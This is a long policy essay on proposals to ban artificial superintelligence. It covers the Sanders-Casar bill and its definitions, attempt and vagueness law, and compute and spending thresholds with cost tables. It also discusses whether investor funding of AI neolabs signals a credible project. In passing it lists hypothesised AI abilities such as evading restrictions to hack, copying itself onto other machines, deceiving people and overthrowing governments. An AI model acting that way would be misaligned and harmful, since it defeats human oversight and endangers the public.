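Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their forthcoming Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The published definition of superintelligence changed during those three weeks.

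Sanders and Casar's early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defined superintelligence as AI whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or which someone could easily modify to reach that level. That is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. The later press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, defines it as AI that "exceeds" human performance "across most domains". Under both versions, an AI also qualifies if it could disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

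Current models probably meet the early definition, since they match skilled people at programming, mathematics and much office work, which is a broad range of tasks on any ordinary reading. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a model called Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested it might qualify as AGI. The later definition is harder to meet, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare models with. The best models may already be ahead of an average adult in most fields of knowledge, but they are not ahead of the leading specialist in each field. A court would also have to decide how to divide human thought into domains before it could say what "most" of them were. Nobody has shown that any current system could overthrow a government, so none is known to meet the alternative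 test.

The word "superintelligence" would not help a court much. The day before Sanders introduced the bill, President Trump announced that US government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", because "artificial" made the technology sound fake (Common Dreams, *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*).

The bill's precursor rules matter more for companies today. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors said in their press release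 that current models can already do both. Reason also cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had lately been improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because AI was helping with the research. It is arguable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but if the sponsors are right about current models, the bill would outlaw the leading companies' existing products. Because it covers possession, it could also apply to anyone who had downloaded a model that was capable enough at hacking.

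That may be what the sponsors want, since the bill would in any case pause advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would cover any system trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, which a cluster of 1,000 H100 chips would reach in about 290 days. Lawyers would have far less to argue about with this threshold than with the list of traits, but it measures only the amount of computing used in training, and the secretary of the new department would have to adjust it every year.

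People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says this applies to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside any company. The Standard reported that others could be banned from the industry for ten years. Companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution.

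The AI bill's 20 years is much less than the penalty for the main nuclear offence, although its sponsors describe it as similar to the existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. 42 U.S.C. § 2122 prohibits knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon without authority, and § 2272(b) sets a sentence of 25 years to life, including for attempts and conspiracies. Twenty years is the maximum under 18 U.S.C. § 832(a), for helping a foreign terrorist power's WMD programme. Both nuclear offences require the defendant to have acted knowingly or wilfully, whereas the AI bill would also punish recklessness, so it could send more kinds of people to prison.

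The bill is in committee and is unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). In November Casar proposed a "skinny bill" targeting only one precursor, recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thought some Republicans might support it. The full bill uses the term once, without defining it.

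### Should precursors be enough, whatever the intent?

Both bills combine outcomes, mental states and precursors. A stricter view is that outcomes and intent are of little use and that a ban should depend on precursors alone. If the law forbids only an AI that could cause human extinction, conclusive proof that someone has built one would come only with the extinction itself, when no courts would remain. The law therefore has to forbid the abilities that would make such a disaster possible. Candidates include an AI's ability to copy itself onto other computers, gather resources on a large scale and systematically deceive people. On this view, anyone who crosses a limit should be liable whatever they intended, just as a manufacturer in Europe is liable for a defective product however careful it was.

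The argument also depends on companies treating a loosely worded AI ban as they treat tax law. Multinationals employ lawyers to find where lawful avoidance becomes unlawful evasion, and then operate close to that line. They would regard any fines as a business expense. A tax system still works if companies avoid most of the tax it was meant to collect, but a ban on superintelligence might fail if one company succeeds in building it. Arms control seems to offer a better model because it uses precise quantities, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or a missile that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

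The timing point is a good reason to have precursor rules, and both bills have them, but the precedents are less helpful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons without defining the term. The plutonium and uranium figures are quantities that inspectors aim to detect, and the missile figures come from an informal agreement among exporting countries. Nuclear law therefore combines a broad prohibition with exact numbers for inspectors. American export law allows civil penalties without proof of fault, but a criminal conviction requires a wilful violation.

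TsviBT had asked whether fuzzy definitions are a problem, given that the legal system uses them routinely. Juries decide whether a killer meant to kill, or whether a man with a crowbar outside a warehouse meant to burgle it. The precursor side answers that society can absorb a wrong verdict in a murder trial but not one here. But precise limits also produce wrong results, and a company can look up beforehand where they will.

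A precise legal definition can still cover the wrong things, as American gun law shows. The federal assault weapons ban of 1994 shows that a campaign can use a simple slogan and leave the details to drafters, who in this case named models, listed features and limited magazines to ten rounds. But several of the listed features had more to do with military appearance than killing power, and comparably powerful hunting rifles stayed legal. A list of AI precursors could fail in the same way. About four months after OpenAI previewed its first reasoning model in 2024, university researchers added similar abilities to an existing model for less than $5,000, which a limit on training compute would have missed.

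Some supporters of a ban would therefore start with definitions that are deliberately too broad and narrow them as knowledge improves, because waiting for perfect wording leaves less time to act and gives the industry longer to build political influence. Others would have the United States and China publish a list of forbidden methods, add that any new route to superintelligence is also forbidden, and enforce the ban with the threat of force. This catch-all might work between governments, but in a criminal court it would be unfair to a developer who could not have known that a method was forbidden.

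The penalty should probably depend on what the state can prove. Crossing a measured limit is a good enough reason to halt a project or withdraw a licence, because a mistake costs money and the authority can reverse it. A long prison sentence should require evidence of what the person knew or intended. The UK draft departs from this by allowing a life sentence for deliberately improving a model's hacking skills, whatever the person's reason.

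### Attempts that could never succeed

An offence based on intent raises the question of how to treat people who try but could not succeed. Under England's Criminal Attempts Act 1981, an attempt requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory", but a person can be guilty even if the facts made the crime impossible. The House of Lords applied this rule in *R v Shivpuri* (1986), upholding the conviction of a man who thought he was carrying illegal drugs when the packet held a harmless vegetable powder. Many American courts require a "substantial step" towards the crime, and they also generally reject the defence that the plan could not have worked.

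The rule applies to weapons as well. In 2016 a federal court in New York sentenced Glendon Scott Crawford to 30 years in prison for plotting to kill Muslims with a remote-controlled X-ray machine mounted on a truck. Undercover FBI agents had supplied the X-ray machine and made sure it did not work. Crawford had still shown what he was willing to do, and he might have found a working machine elsewhere.

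By the same reasoning, a man who sincerely tried to create superintelligence by wiring together pocket calculators could be guilty of attempting it, though convicting him would protect nobody. The Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their laws, lets a judge reduce or dismiss a charge when an attempt is so unlikely to succeed that neither the act nor the person is dangerous. An AI ban that relied on intent would need a similar provision. Without one, the authority could raise its conviction count by prosecuting people who had no chance of success while credible projects continued.

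A mistake about what counts as superintelligence, by contrast, does excuse the defendant. Suppose a founder believes that any chatbot able to pass a bar exam is a superintelligence, and sets out to build one. The statute does not forbid what he is trying to build, so he has attempted no crime. Since companies and politicians use the word loosely, prosecutors would have to prove what a defendant meant by it. A business plan that described an AI able to outwit governments would be good evidence, unlike a slogan.

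The law of attempt also affects when an authority can act. An English court would probably treat registering a company and approaching investors as mere preparation, but starting a training run as an attempt. ControlAI's draft does not depend on this distinction, because it makes any "activities designed to develop" superintelligence a complete offence, which could include raising money. US federal law has no general crime of attempt, so Congress has to write attempts into each offence. The sponsors' summary provides penalties for anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the ban. Attempt normally requires intent, so it would not cover a laboratory that only ran the risk of creating superintelligence. Both bills therefore also rely on recklessness.

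### Vagueness and free speech in American courts

The US Constitution does not allow Congress to punish people under a law so unclear that they have to guess what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how risky it was. A ban on any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence has a similar weakness, since nobody has seen superintelligence arise and a judge would have to imagine how it would happen. "Greatly accelerate" is also unclear without a baseline.

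The government could reasonably reply that the court accepted in *Johnson* that laws may ask juries to judge the risk of what a defendant actually did. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), it had upheld criminal penalties under antitrust law, although businessmen had to estimate how much restraint of trade was too much. Requiring proof of knowledge or intent also helps, because someone who knows that his conduct is forbidden can hardly claim he had no warning. The 10²⁵ threshold and the more concrete of the six traits would therefore probably survive, and the catch-all would be the most likely to be struck down.

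A separate objection is that a ban could restrict speech, because software is written in language. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. But in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed. The same distinction could support a ban on training or running a dangerous system, though a ban on publishing a paper about training methods would be much harder to defend. The nearest precedent is from 1979, when a judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another publication printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on the judge's order.

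Slogans are speech, so the government could not punish a company for telling the public that superintelligence would be wonderful and that Congress should allow it. But courts do let prosecutors use a defendant's words to prove intent, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Wisconsin v. Mitchell* (1993). Companies would probably stop making such statements, so an authority that depended on them would find plenty of evidence in its first year and very little afterwards.

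### Three organisations

An authority might investigate any of these three invented organisations. A six-person startup promises "superintelligence for everyone by 2030" and owns no chips. A large laboratory trains its newest model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and calls its products "assistants". A university group has found a training method that needs only a third of the usual compute, and tested it on 64 H100 chips for 30 days.

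| | Outcome | Intent | Precursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Not guilty | Possibly guilty | Probably not guilty |
| Large laboratory | Hard to prove | Hard to prove | Guilty |
| University group | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |

An outcome definition does not cover the startup, because it has no system to test. Its slogan suggests intent, and if the staff have begun writing code with that aim, the hopelessness of the project is no defence. Saying that the slogan was only marketing would help the founder against this charge, but investors who had believed it might then accuse him of fraud. If he had raised £50 million, the pitch documents would show his intent more clearly, but the amount would not itself be part of the offence. The precursor rules would probably not cover him, except that the UK draft defines accelerants as objectives. If he planned to have AI systems do the research,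 he might therefore be guilty before they had achieved anything.

If the case against the large laboratory depended on outcome, experts would dispute whether its model could defeat the police or the army. If it depended on intent, the laboratory's lawyers would point to years of documents about helpful assistants, and the prosecutor would need private messages that showed a larger aim. The precursor rules avoid both disputes. The training run was twelve times the American threshold, and tests could show whether the model can hack or carry out AI research. The UK draft would count improving the model's hacking skills as facilitating superintelligence, even if the company had done so only to protect customers.

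The university group has built nothing dangerous and wants only to make training cheaper. Its experiment used about 6.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/150 of the American threshold, and its method improves AI in general rather than any of the listed skills. Yet if the large laboratory adopted the method, its existing chips could do the work of three times as many. That would do more to bring superintelligence closer than anything the startup is likely to do. To prevent it, the law would have to restrict research on algorithms, as MIRI proposes. At $2 per chip per hour, the group's experiment would have cost about $92,000, too little for an authority watching for large sums to notice.

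## Using funding as a legal trigger and a warning sign

A legislature can impose duties on developers that spend or earn more than a set sum. Officials can also treat funding as evidence that a project might succeed, reasoning that investors who put a billion dollars into a laboratory with nothing to sell must think its research could work. A legal trigger needs a figure that a developer can calculate and an inspector can check, while evidence can be rougher because officials weigh it alongside whatever else they know. American lawmakers have mostly used money as a trigger, usually together with a count of computing operations, and mostly to require safety plans and reports from large companies. A ban would depend on these figures much more heavily than those requirements do.

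### Spending thresholds in American law

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to a model if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Developers would have estimated the cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips would have reached the same estimate as one that rented them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

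The drafters had added the dollar figure late. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) recounts critics' objection that quite ordinary models would pass 10²⁶ operations as computing costs fell. The bill would also have raised the $100 million threshold each year with inflation. That makes sense for a law meant to leave small companies alone, but it would weaken a ban, because the threshold would rise while the cost of building a dangerous system fell.

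California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the 10²⁶ figure but replaces the spending test with a revenue test, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Anyone who has trained a model above that threshold, or started to, must publish a short report when they release it and tell the state about serious safety incidents. The heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

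New York made the same change. Its RAISE Act originally applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. In March 2026, the governor signed an amendment that adopted California's revenue test, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, as does a similar law in Illinois, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

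Revenue is a practical measure because companies already report it to tax authorities and often to auditors, and by January a developer knows whether it passed the limit last year. California instructs the officials who review its definitions each year to consider whether outsiders can verify them. But a laboratory that plans to sell nothing until it has built superintelligence would not reach $500 million in revenue before then. It would not have to publish reports on its models either, because that duty begins when a developer releases a model. California could learn almost nothing about the laboratory unless something went seriously wrong.

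*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, an August 2026 blueprint for a federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), returned to spending as a legal trigger. The law would cover a developer that has begun at least one training run of 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year. Because the sum includes all of a developer's training, a company could not stay below it by spreading the cost over several models. However, a developer must meet both tests, so one that reached the same ability with 10²⁵ operations would not be covered, however much it spent. ARI concedes that computing is an imperfect guide to ability. It wants the regulator to review the figure on a fixed schedule and eventually to define frontier models by what they can do.

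### The case for counting a company's total research spending

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a legal scholar, would base the legal trigger on a developer's spending rather than on individual models. Their sample wording for a statute defines "covered artificial intelligence research and development" as "any activity intended to develop or train one or more advanced artificial intelligence models" on large and varied data. The work must have the "express or foreseeable aim" of producing a system that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning "comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A "covered frontier developer" would be anyone who spent more than $1 billion on such work in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A legislature could choose another sum or count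 only spending on computing.

Their main argument against model-based thresholds is that training compute no longer predicts a model's ability well. OpenAI released o1 in the month of the California veto. The model works through a problem before answering and does better the longer it runs. A smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, yet it beat many larger models at mathematics and programming. Developers can also run hundreds of small models together, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that a group like this is safer than one large model.

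They also doubt that anyone can say exactly what training compute includes. A developer may use one model to generate training data for another, and it is unclear whether that work counts. Training runs often fail and restart from an earlier point, so some of the computing is repeated. If a model keeps learning after its release, serving customers becomes a kind of training. The hardest case is a large model that invents a better design, which the developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. Each state could answer these questions differently, and companies would prefer the answers that kept them below the threshold.

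A law could avoid proxies such as funding by applying only to models with dangerous abilities, but then developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. Some dangers do not come from any particular model. For instance, a company might let a foreign government steal a valuable algorithm, or hire someone who sabotages its safety systems.

Counting total spending settles some of the arguments about computing. Failed runs and practice material both cost money, so they count without any special rule. Other arguments return in a new form. If a model learns while it serves customers, the company has to divide its electricity bill between research and sales. A firm that spent $1.2 billion could describe $300 million of it as product engineering and fall below the limit. The "foreseeable aim" of human-level reasoning also brings back the disputes about intent that a spending limit was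 supposed to avoid.

The greater difficulty is that the proposal has a different purpose from a ban. Ball and Ramakrishnan want the government to monitor the five to ten American firms at the frontier to learn what the risks are. They see leaving everyone else out as an advantage, because it spares startups and saves officials' time. They admit that their trigger would not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to developers well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer to that. A ban would need one, because a small project that succeeded would do as much harm as a large one.

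The rules differ most in how they treat a well-funded laboratory with no revenue. Suppose one spends $400 million a year on research, including $150 million on a single training run of 1.35 × 10²⁶ operations.

| Rule | Money test | Does it cover the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Over $100 million to train one model | Yes |
| California and New York | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Lighter duties only |
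| ARI | At least $100 million a year on training | Yes |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Over $1 billion a year on research | No |

### What a training run costs

Whether a sum of money can stand in for a limit on training depends on the price of computing. For someone who rents chips,

cost = operations × price per chip-hour ÷ (useful operations per second × 3,600).

Suppose an H100 does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, slightly more than the 4 × 10¹⁴ used earlier for a typical run. That is 1.8 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so a run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the run costs about $111 million. Rental prices vary with contract length and chip type, so the table also gives the cost at half and double that price.

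| Operations | Chip-hours | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 560 | $560 | $1,100 | $2,200 |
| 10²⁴ | 560,000 | $560,000 | $1.1 million | $2.2 million |
| 10²⁵ | 5.6 million | $5.6 million | $11 million | $22 million |
| 10²⁶ | 56 million | $56 million | $111 million | $222 million |

The Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model provides a rough check on the costs in the table. DeepSeek reported in December 2024 that training V3 had taken 2.788 million chip-hours. It also assumed a price of $2 per chip-hour, for a total of $5.6 million. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each fragment of text, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion fragments, so the run took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Each chip therefore did about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At that rate, the costs in the table would be about 50% higher.

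MIRI's proposed treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. A run of that size costs about $1.1 million, so a trigger of $100 million, the figure in SB 1047, is roughly 90 times too high to catch it. Higher chip rental prices would not solve this, because one chip would have to rent for $180 an hour before the run cost $100 million. Training DeepSeek's V3 took more than three times the computing that MIRI would allow, but cost about one-eighteenth of the SB 1047 figure. The pause in the Sanders bill, which starts at 10²⁵ operations, would also cover runs that cost only about $11 million.

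The two tests in SB 1047 would also have diverged as the price of computing changed. At $1.80 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs $100 million. If the price fell to $1, a developer could carry out 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations before reaching the dollar limit, and the operations test would no longer affect which projects were covered.

An authority could lower its trigger to $1 million, but many businesses spend that much on computing. Some run other companies' models, while others recommend films or simulate car crashes. Officials could not tell these uses apart by the size of the bill, so they would have to ask each business what it was using the chips for. At the bottom of the table, 10²¹ operations cost about as much as a good laptop, which is too little for any financial control to detect.

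A serious attempt at superintelligence takes much more than one small run, and today's leading developers spend far more than $100 million, so a trigger at that level would cover the companies most likely to succeed now. It would work less well each year as algorithms improved. If better algorithms cut the computing needed by two-thirds annually, as assumed earlier, a developer could match the $111 million run for about $1.4 million after four years ($111 million ÷ 3⁴).

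### What officials can infer from investors' money

Some laboratories have raised large sums without selling anything. Investors call them neolabs, and famous researchers founded most of them. Singh reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that *The Economist* counted 29 that started within two years and had together raised $23 billion. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product.

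Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) in June 2024. Its website promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". SSI raised $1 billion that September and $2 billion the following April. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia bought a large stake, although SSI still had no product, as Dina noted in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026). Nvidia did not disclose the sum, but Bloomberg put it at $5 billion, according to Verdict's *Nvidia to invest billions in Ilya Sutskever's AI venture*. That would bring SSI's total funding to about $8 billion.

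Ineffable Intelligence, a London company, raised $1.1 billion at a $5.1 billion valuation in April 2026 in its seed round, normally a startup's first. Its founder, David Silver, led research at Google DeepMind on systems that learn by trial and error, including the program that beat the world champion at Go. He describes his mission as "making first contact with superintelligence" (City AM, *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*). In September the company added six more people it calls cofounders (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026), and it still aimed to reach superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

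The state-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million in Ineffable, according to Channel NewsAsia's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*. Sovereign AI, a government venture fund, also invested. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, the technology secretary praised "a company at the very frontier of AI". Five months later, the government declined to support a ban on superintelligence. If Parliament had already passed ControlAI's draft, which binds the Crown, prosecutors might have had to consider whether ministers had facilitated an offence.

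AMI Labs, which the French computer scientist Yann LeCun founded after leaving Meta, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. LeCun considers language models a dead end. AMI is working on "world models", which learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings, and it plans to do research before it sells anything, according to Observer's *Yann LeCun's Paris A.I. Startup AMI Labs Raises Record $1B Seed Round* (2026). "In six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding," its chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, predicted in Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*. If he is right, officials who read pitch documents would often find a term that companies use because it is fashionable with investors.

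These rounds most reliably indicate what the laboratories can afford. At $2 per chip-hour, $1.1 billion would pay for about ten training runs of 10²⁶ operations, or about a thousand of 10²⁴. An authority can conclude, without guessing anyone's beliefs, that Ineffable could break MIRI's limit at any time. But it could not tell from the funding whether the company had done so, spent the money on salaries, or left it in the bank.

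Investors' estimates of the chance of success are much harder to infer. If building superintelligence would make a company worth $1 trillion to its shareholders, an investor who bought in at a valuation of $5.1 billion would break even with about a 0.5% chance of success (5.1 ÷ 1,000). If success were worth only $100 billion, the chance would have to be about 5%. Investors might accept even lower chances, since the company could also earn money from lesser discoveries or be bought by a larger firm that wanted its staff. The same valuation is therefore consistent with very different beliefs, most of them pessimistic. A project with a 1 in 200 chance of success is hardly credible in the ordinary sense, though an authority that feared extinction might still want to stop it.

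Investors also have little to examine when there is no product, so they often judge the founder. A partner at the venture firm Sequoia said that fewer than a handful of people had done truly foundational work and that Silver was one of them. That is a reasonable basis for an investment, but an authority could read Silver's publications itself, and the $1.1 billion adds little evidence beyond them. Nvidia's stake in SSI might be better evidence, because Nvidia said it had seen the laboratory's "closely guarded" research before investing. But Nvidia also stood to gain chip sales, because SSI had relied mainly on Google's chips and the deal moved it to Nvidia's, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia invests in Ilya Sutskever's AI lab*. Some of the $5 billion will presumably return to Nvidia as payment for chips.

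The forecasting company FutureSearch draws nearly the opposite conclusion from these rounds. In *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence*, it argues that investors in neolabs must expect AI to progress slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic are trying to automate AI research, and they have far more computing power, money and staff. If AI is about to start improving itself, one of them will probably achieve this first and the neolabs will be worth little. A neolab pays off only if AI transforms the economy more than ten years from now, perhaps by a different method. The table shows the money each laboratory has raised, along with FutureSearch's median forecasts of each laboratory's computing power and of when it will first have a model among the world's top five. Discovery Loop's funding figure comes from UA.News' *Startup co-founded by Google's former chief scientist raises $1.2 billion*.

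| Laboratory | Raised | Computing at end of 2028 (gigawatts) | First top-five model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | $8 billion | 0.29 | April 2031 |
| Reflection AI | $4.6 billion | 0.12 | October 2031 |
| Thinking Machines | over $2 billion | 0.9 | January 2032 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | 0.16 | October 2036 |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | 0.21 | January 2038 |
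| AMI Labs | $1.0 billion | 0.028 | June 2039 |

The forecasts are very uncertain. SSI's range runs from November 2027 to July 2039, and the ranges for four of the six laboratories extend to "never". The argument about investors also assumes that they hold one consistent view of the future, but many of them spread their money. Google invested in Ineffable, and Google's parent company invested in Discovery Loop, while Google DeepMind pursues AGI itself, so those stakes look more like insurance than a bet on slow progress. Other investors may hope to sell their shares long before anyone knows who was right. Silver and Sutskever, who will decide what their laboratories build, have said plainly that they want to build superintelligence.

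Even so, FutureSearch's argument gives officials a reason not to treat a large funding round as a sign of imminent danger, and the results so far support it. Thinking Machines' first model ranked thirteenth when it appeared. Reflection AI's, released in October 2026, scored 30 on a widely used index on which the fifth-best model scored 54. The table also shows that money and computing are only loosely connected. SSI has raised about four times as much as Thinking Machines, but FutureSearch expects it to have a third of the computing. Ineffable and AMI raised almost the same amount, but the computing forecast for Ineffable is nearly six times higher.

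AMI comes last in the table but could still be dangerous. If each H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts of a data centre's power, AMI's forecast of 28 megawatts would run 20,000 of them, enough to complete 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

Investors keep funding new AI laboratories. Discovery Loop, whose founders include Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, closed its seed round in December 2026 with a staff of 43. It has already run more than 5,000 cycles in which AI agents worked to improve its models and infrastructure. Mirendil, a San Francisco laboratory, raised $1 billion in November, five months after a $200 million seed round, as Rojas reported in *Mirendil raises $1 billion Series A five months after launch* (2026). According to Ámbito's *Neolabs*, Flapping Airplanes also raised $1 billion, without having a product, to look for ways to train AI with less data and computing.

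### How funding misstates effort

A project holds a funding round only when it needs outside money. Google and Meta can pay for AI research from advertising profits, and DeepSeek was funded by High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that created it. An authority that followed funding rounds would learn a lot about AMI Labs and almost nothing about Google DeepMind. A trigger based on spending would in principle cover companies that fund their own research, but large companies usually publish one figure for all their research, so the law would have to require a breakdown.

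Governments can pay for a project from a ministry's budget, and a military project's budget may be secret. A rule copied from Resolution 1540 would often exempt these projects anyway. Even disclosed investments can be hard to measure. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that Britain's Sovereign AI fund typically invests between £1 million and £10 million in a company, but that the government will not reveal the size of its stake in Ineffable.

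The UK Sovereign AI Fund also gives some companies time on a national supercomputer instead of cash, advertising up to a million chip-hours. If those chips match the H100 assumed above, that is enough for 1.8 × 10¹⁸ × 1,000,000 = 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations, almost twice what MIRI's treaty would allow in a single run. The company's accounts might show no spending. Private backers also provide computing directly, as Alphabet is doing for Discovery Loop in its first year. FutureSearch leaves computing credits without a stated price out of its totals. SB 1047 would have counted such gifts, because it valued computing at market prices regardless of who paid. ARI's test refers to what a developer "has spent", so it would need a similar rule.

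A company might also divide a project among several subsidiaries, each spending less than the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that courts and regulators already have ways to deal with this. A court can disregard a company that exists only to evade the law, and banking regulators treat firms under common control as one. California's law adds up the revenue of affiliates for the same reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect evasion to be obvious, since so few firms are at the frontier. Their argument is convincing for a famous company but not for a covert project, whose backers would try to hide the connection between the firms.

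Common-control rules also do not cover independent companies. One firm could spend $60 million training a model and sell the weights to another, which could spend $60 million improving it, and neither would have spent $100 million. SB 1047 would probably not have covered this, because its lower limits for improving an existing model applied only if the original was above the main threshold. California's current law handles it better because it adds the computing used for later changes to the computing used for the original run. Measuring spending by calendar year leaves another gap. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording, a company could spend $900 million on research from October to December and another $900 million from January to March without passing $1 billion in either calendar year, as long as it spent nothing else in those years.

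Accounting choices can change the reported cost of the same work. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure left out its earlier research and experiments, as the company stated. A company that owns its chips can also choose how many years to spread their cost over. If it buys H100s for $30,000 each and assumes three years of constant use, each chip-hour costs $1.14, and a run of 10²⁶ operations appears in the accounts as about $63 million. If it assumes six years, the same run costs about $32 million. Electricity and buildings would add to both figures, but either total could still be below $100 million, while renting the chips would have cost $111 million.

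An authority could prevent this by pricing every chip-hour at a published market rate instead of relying on the company's books. It would need reliable records of how many chips the company used and for how long. With those, it could calculate the number of operations directly and would no longer need the dollar figure.

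## Telling a credible project from hype

Officials with an exact count of a company's chips could work out how large a model it could train, but not whether its researchers know how to build what they have promised. For that, they would need other evidence, such as whom the company has hired and how its models perform. Much of that evidence comes from people who have a reason to mislead officials.

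### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it takes no money or effort. An empty project can promise superintelligence as easily as a serious one, so the promise does little to distinguish them. A costly signal is an action that does take money or effort. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973, using education as his example. Even if a degree taught nothing useful, it could help employers identify able people, provided that able people found it easier to earn than others did.

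An expensive sign of credible effort distinguishes a serious project from an empty one only if the empty one would have to spend more on it than it would gain. Suppose a sign brings a company $50 million of investment. If a serious project can produce it for $10 million and an empty one would have to spend $80 million, only the serious project will produce it. Some signs, such as a smart headquarters, cost both the same. If that cost is $10 million, both will produce the sign and investors won't be able to use it to tell them apart.

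Officials could express the value of a sign as a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = share of credible projects that show the sign ÷ share of other projects that show it.

If 90% of credible projects and 90% of the others show a sign, the ratio of those rates is 1, and seeing the sign should not change anyone's estimate of whether a project is credible. If 90% of credible projects and 5% of the others show it, the ratio is 18, and seeing the sign multiplies the odds that a project is credible by 18.

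Ordinary corporate talk about AI seems to have a ratio close to 1. In *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, Wen and Guo (2026) compared what Chinese listed companies told investors about AI between 2018 and mid-2025 with what they did later. They measured action by algorithm patents, AI assets on the balance sheet and the share of pay that went to key technical staff. Talk did not predict later action, and the gap between talk and action was wider among companies that had trouble raising money. They cite a 2025 study by Li that found much the same in the United States. Their measure of talk partly explains the result, because it combines the number of AI terms in a company's reports with a rating of how exaggerated its slides are, so a company that discussed AI often but soberly would have scored lower.

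Shares in the companies with the most exaggerated claims did unusually well for three to six months, then did badly over the following six. Long-term investors, such as social security funds, were better at spotting these companies and sold their shares in them. Wen and Guo identify site visits as one way these investors spotted them.

### American cases against false AI claims

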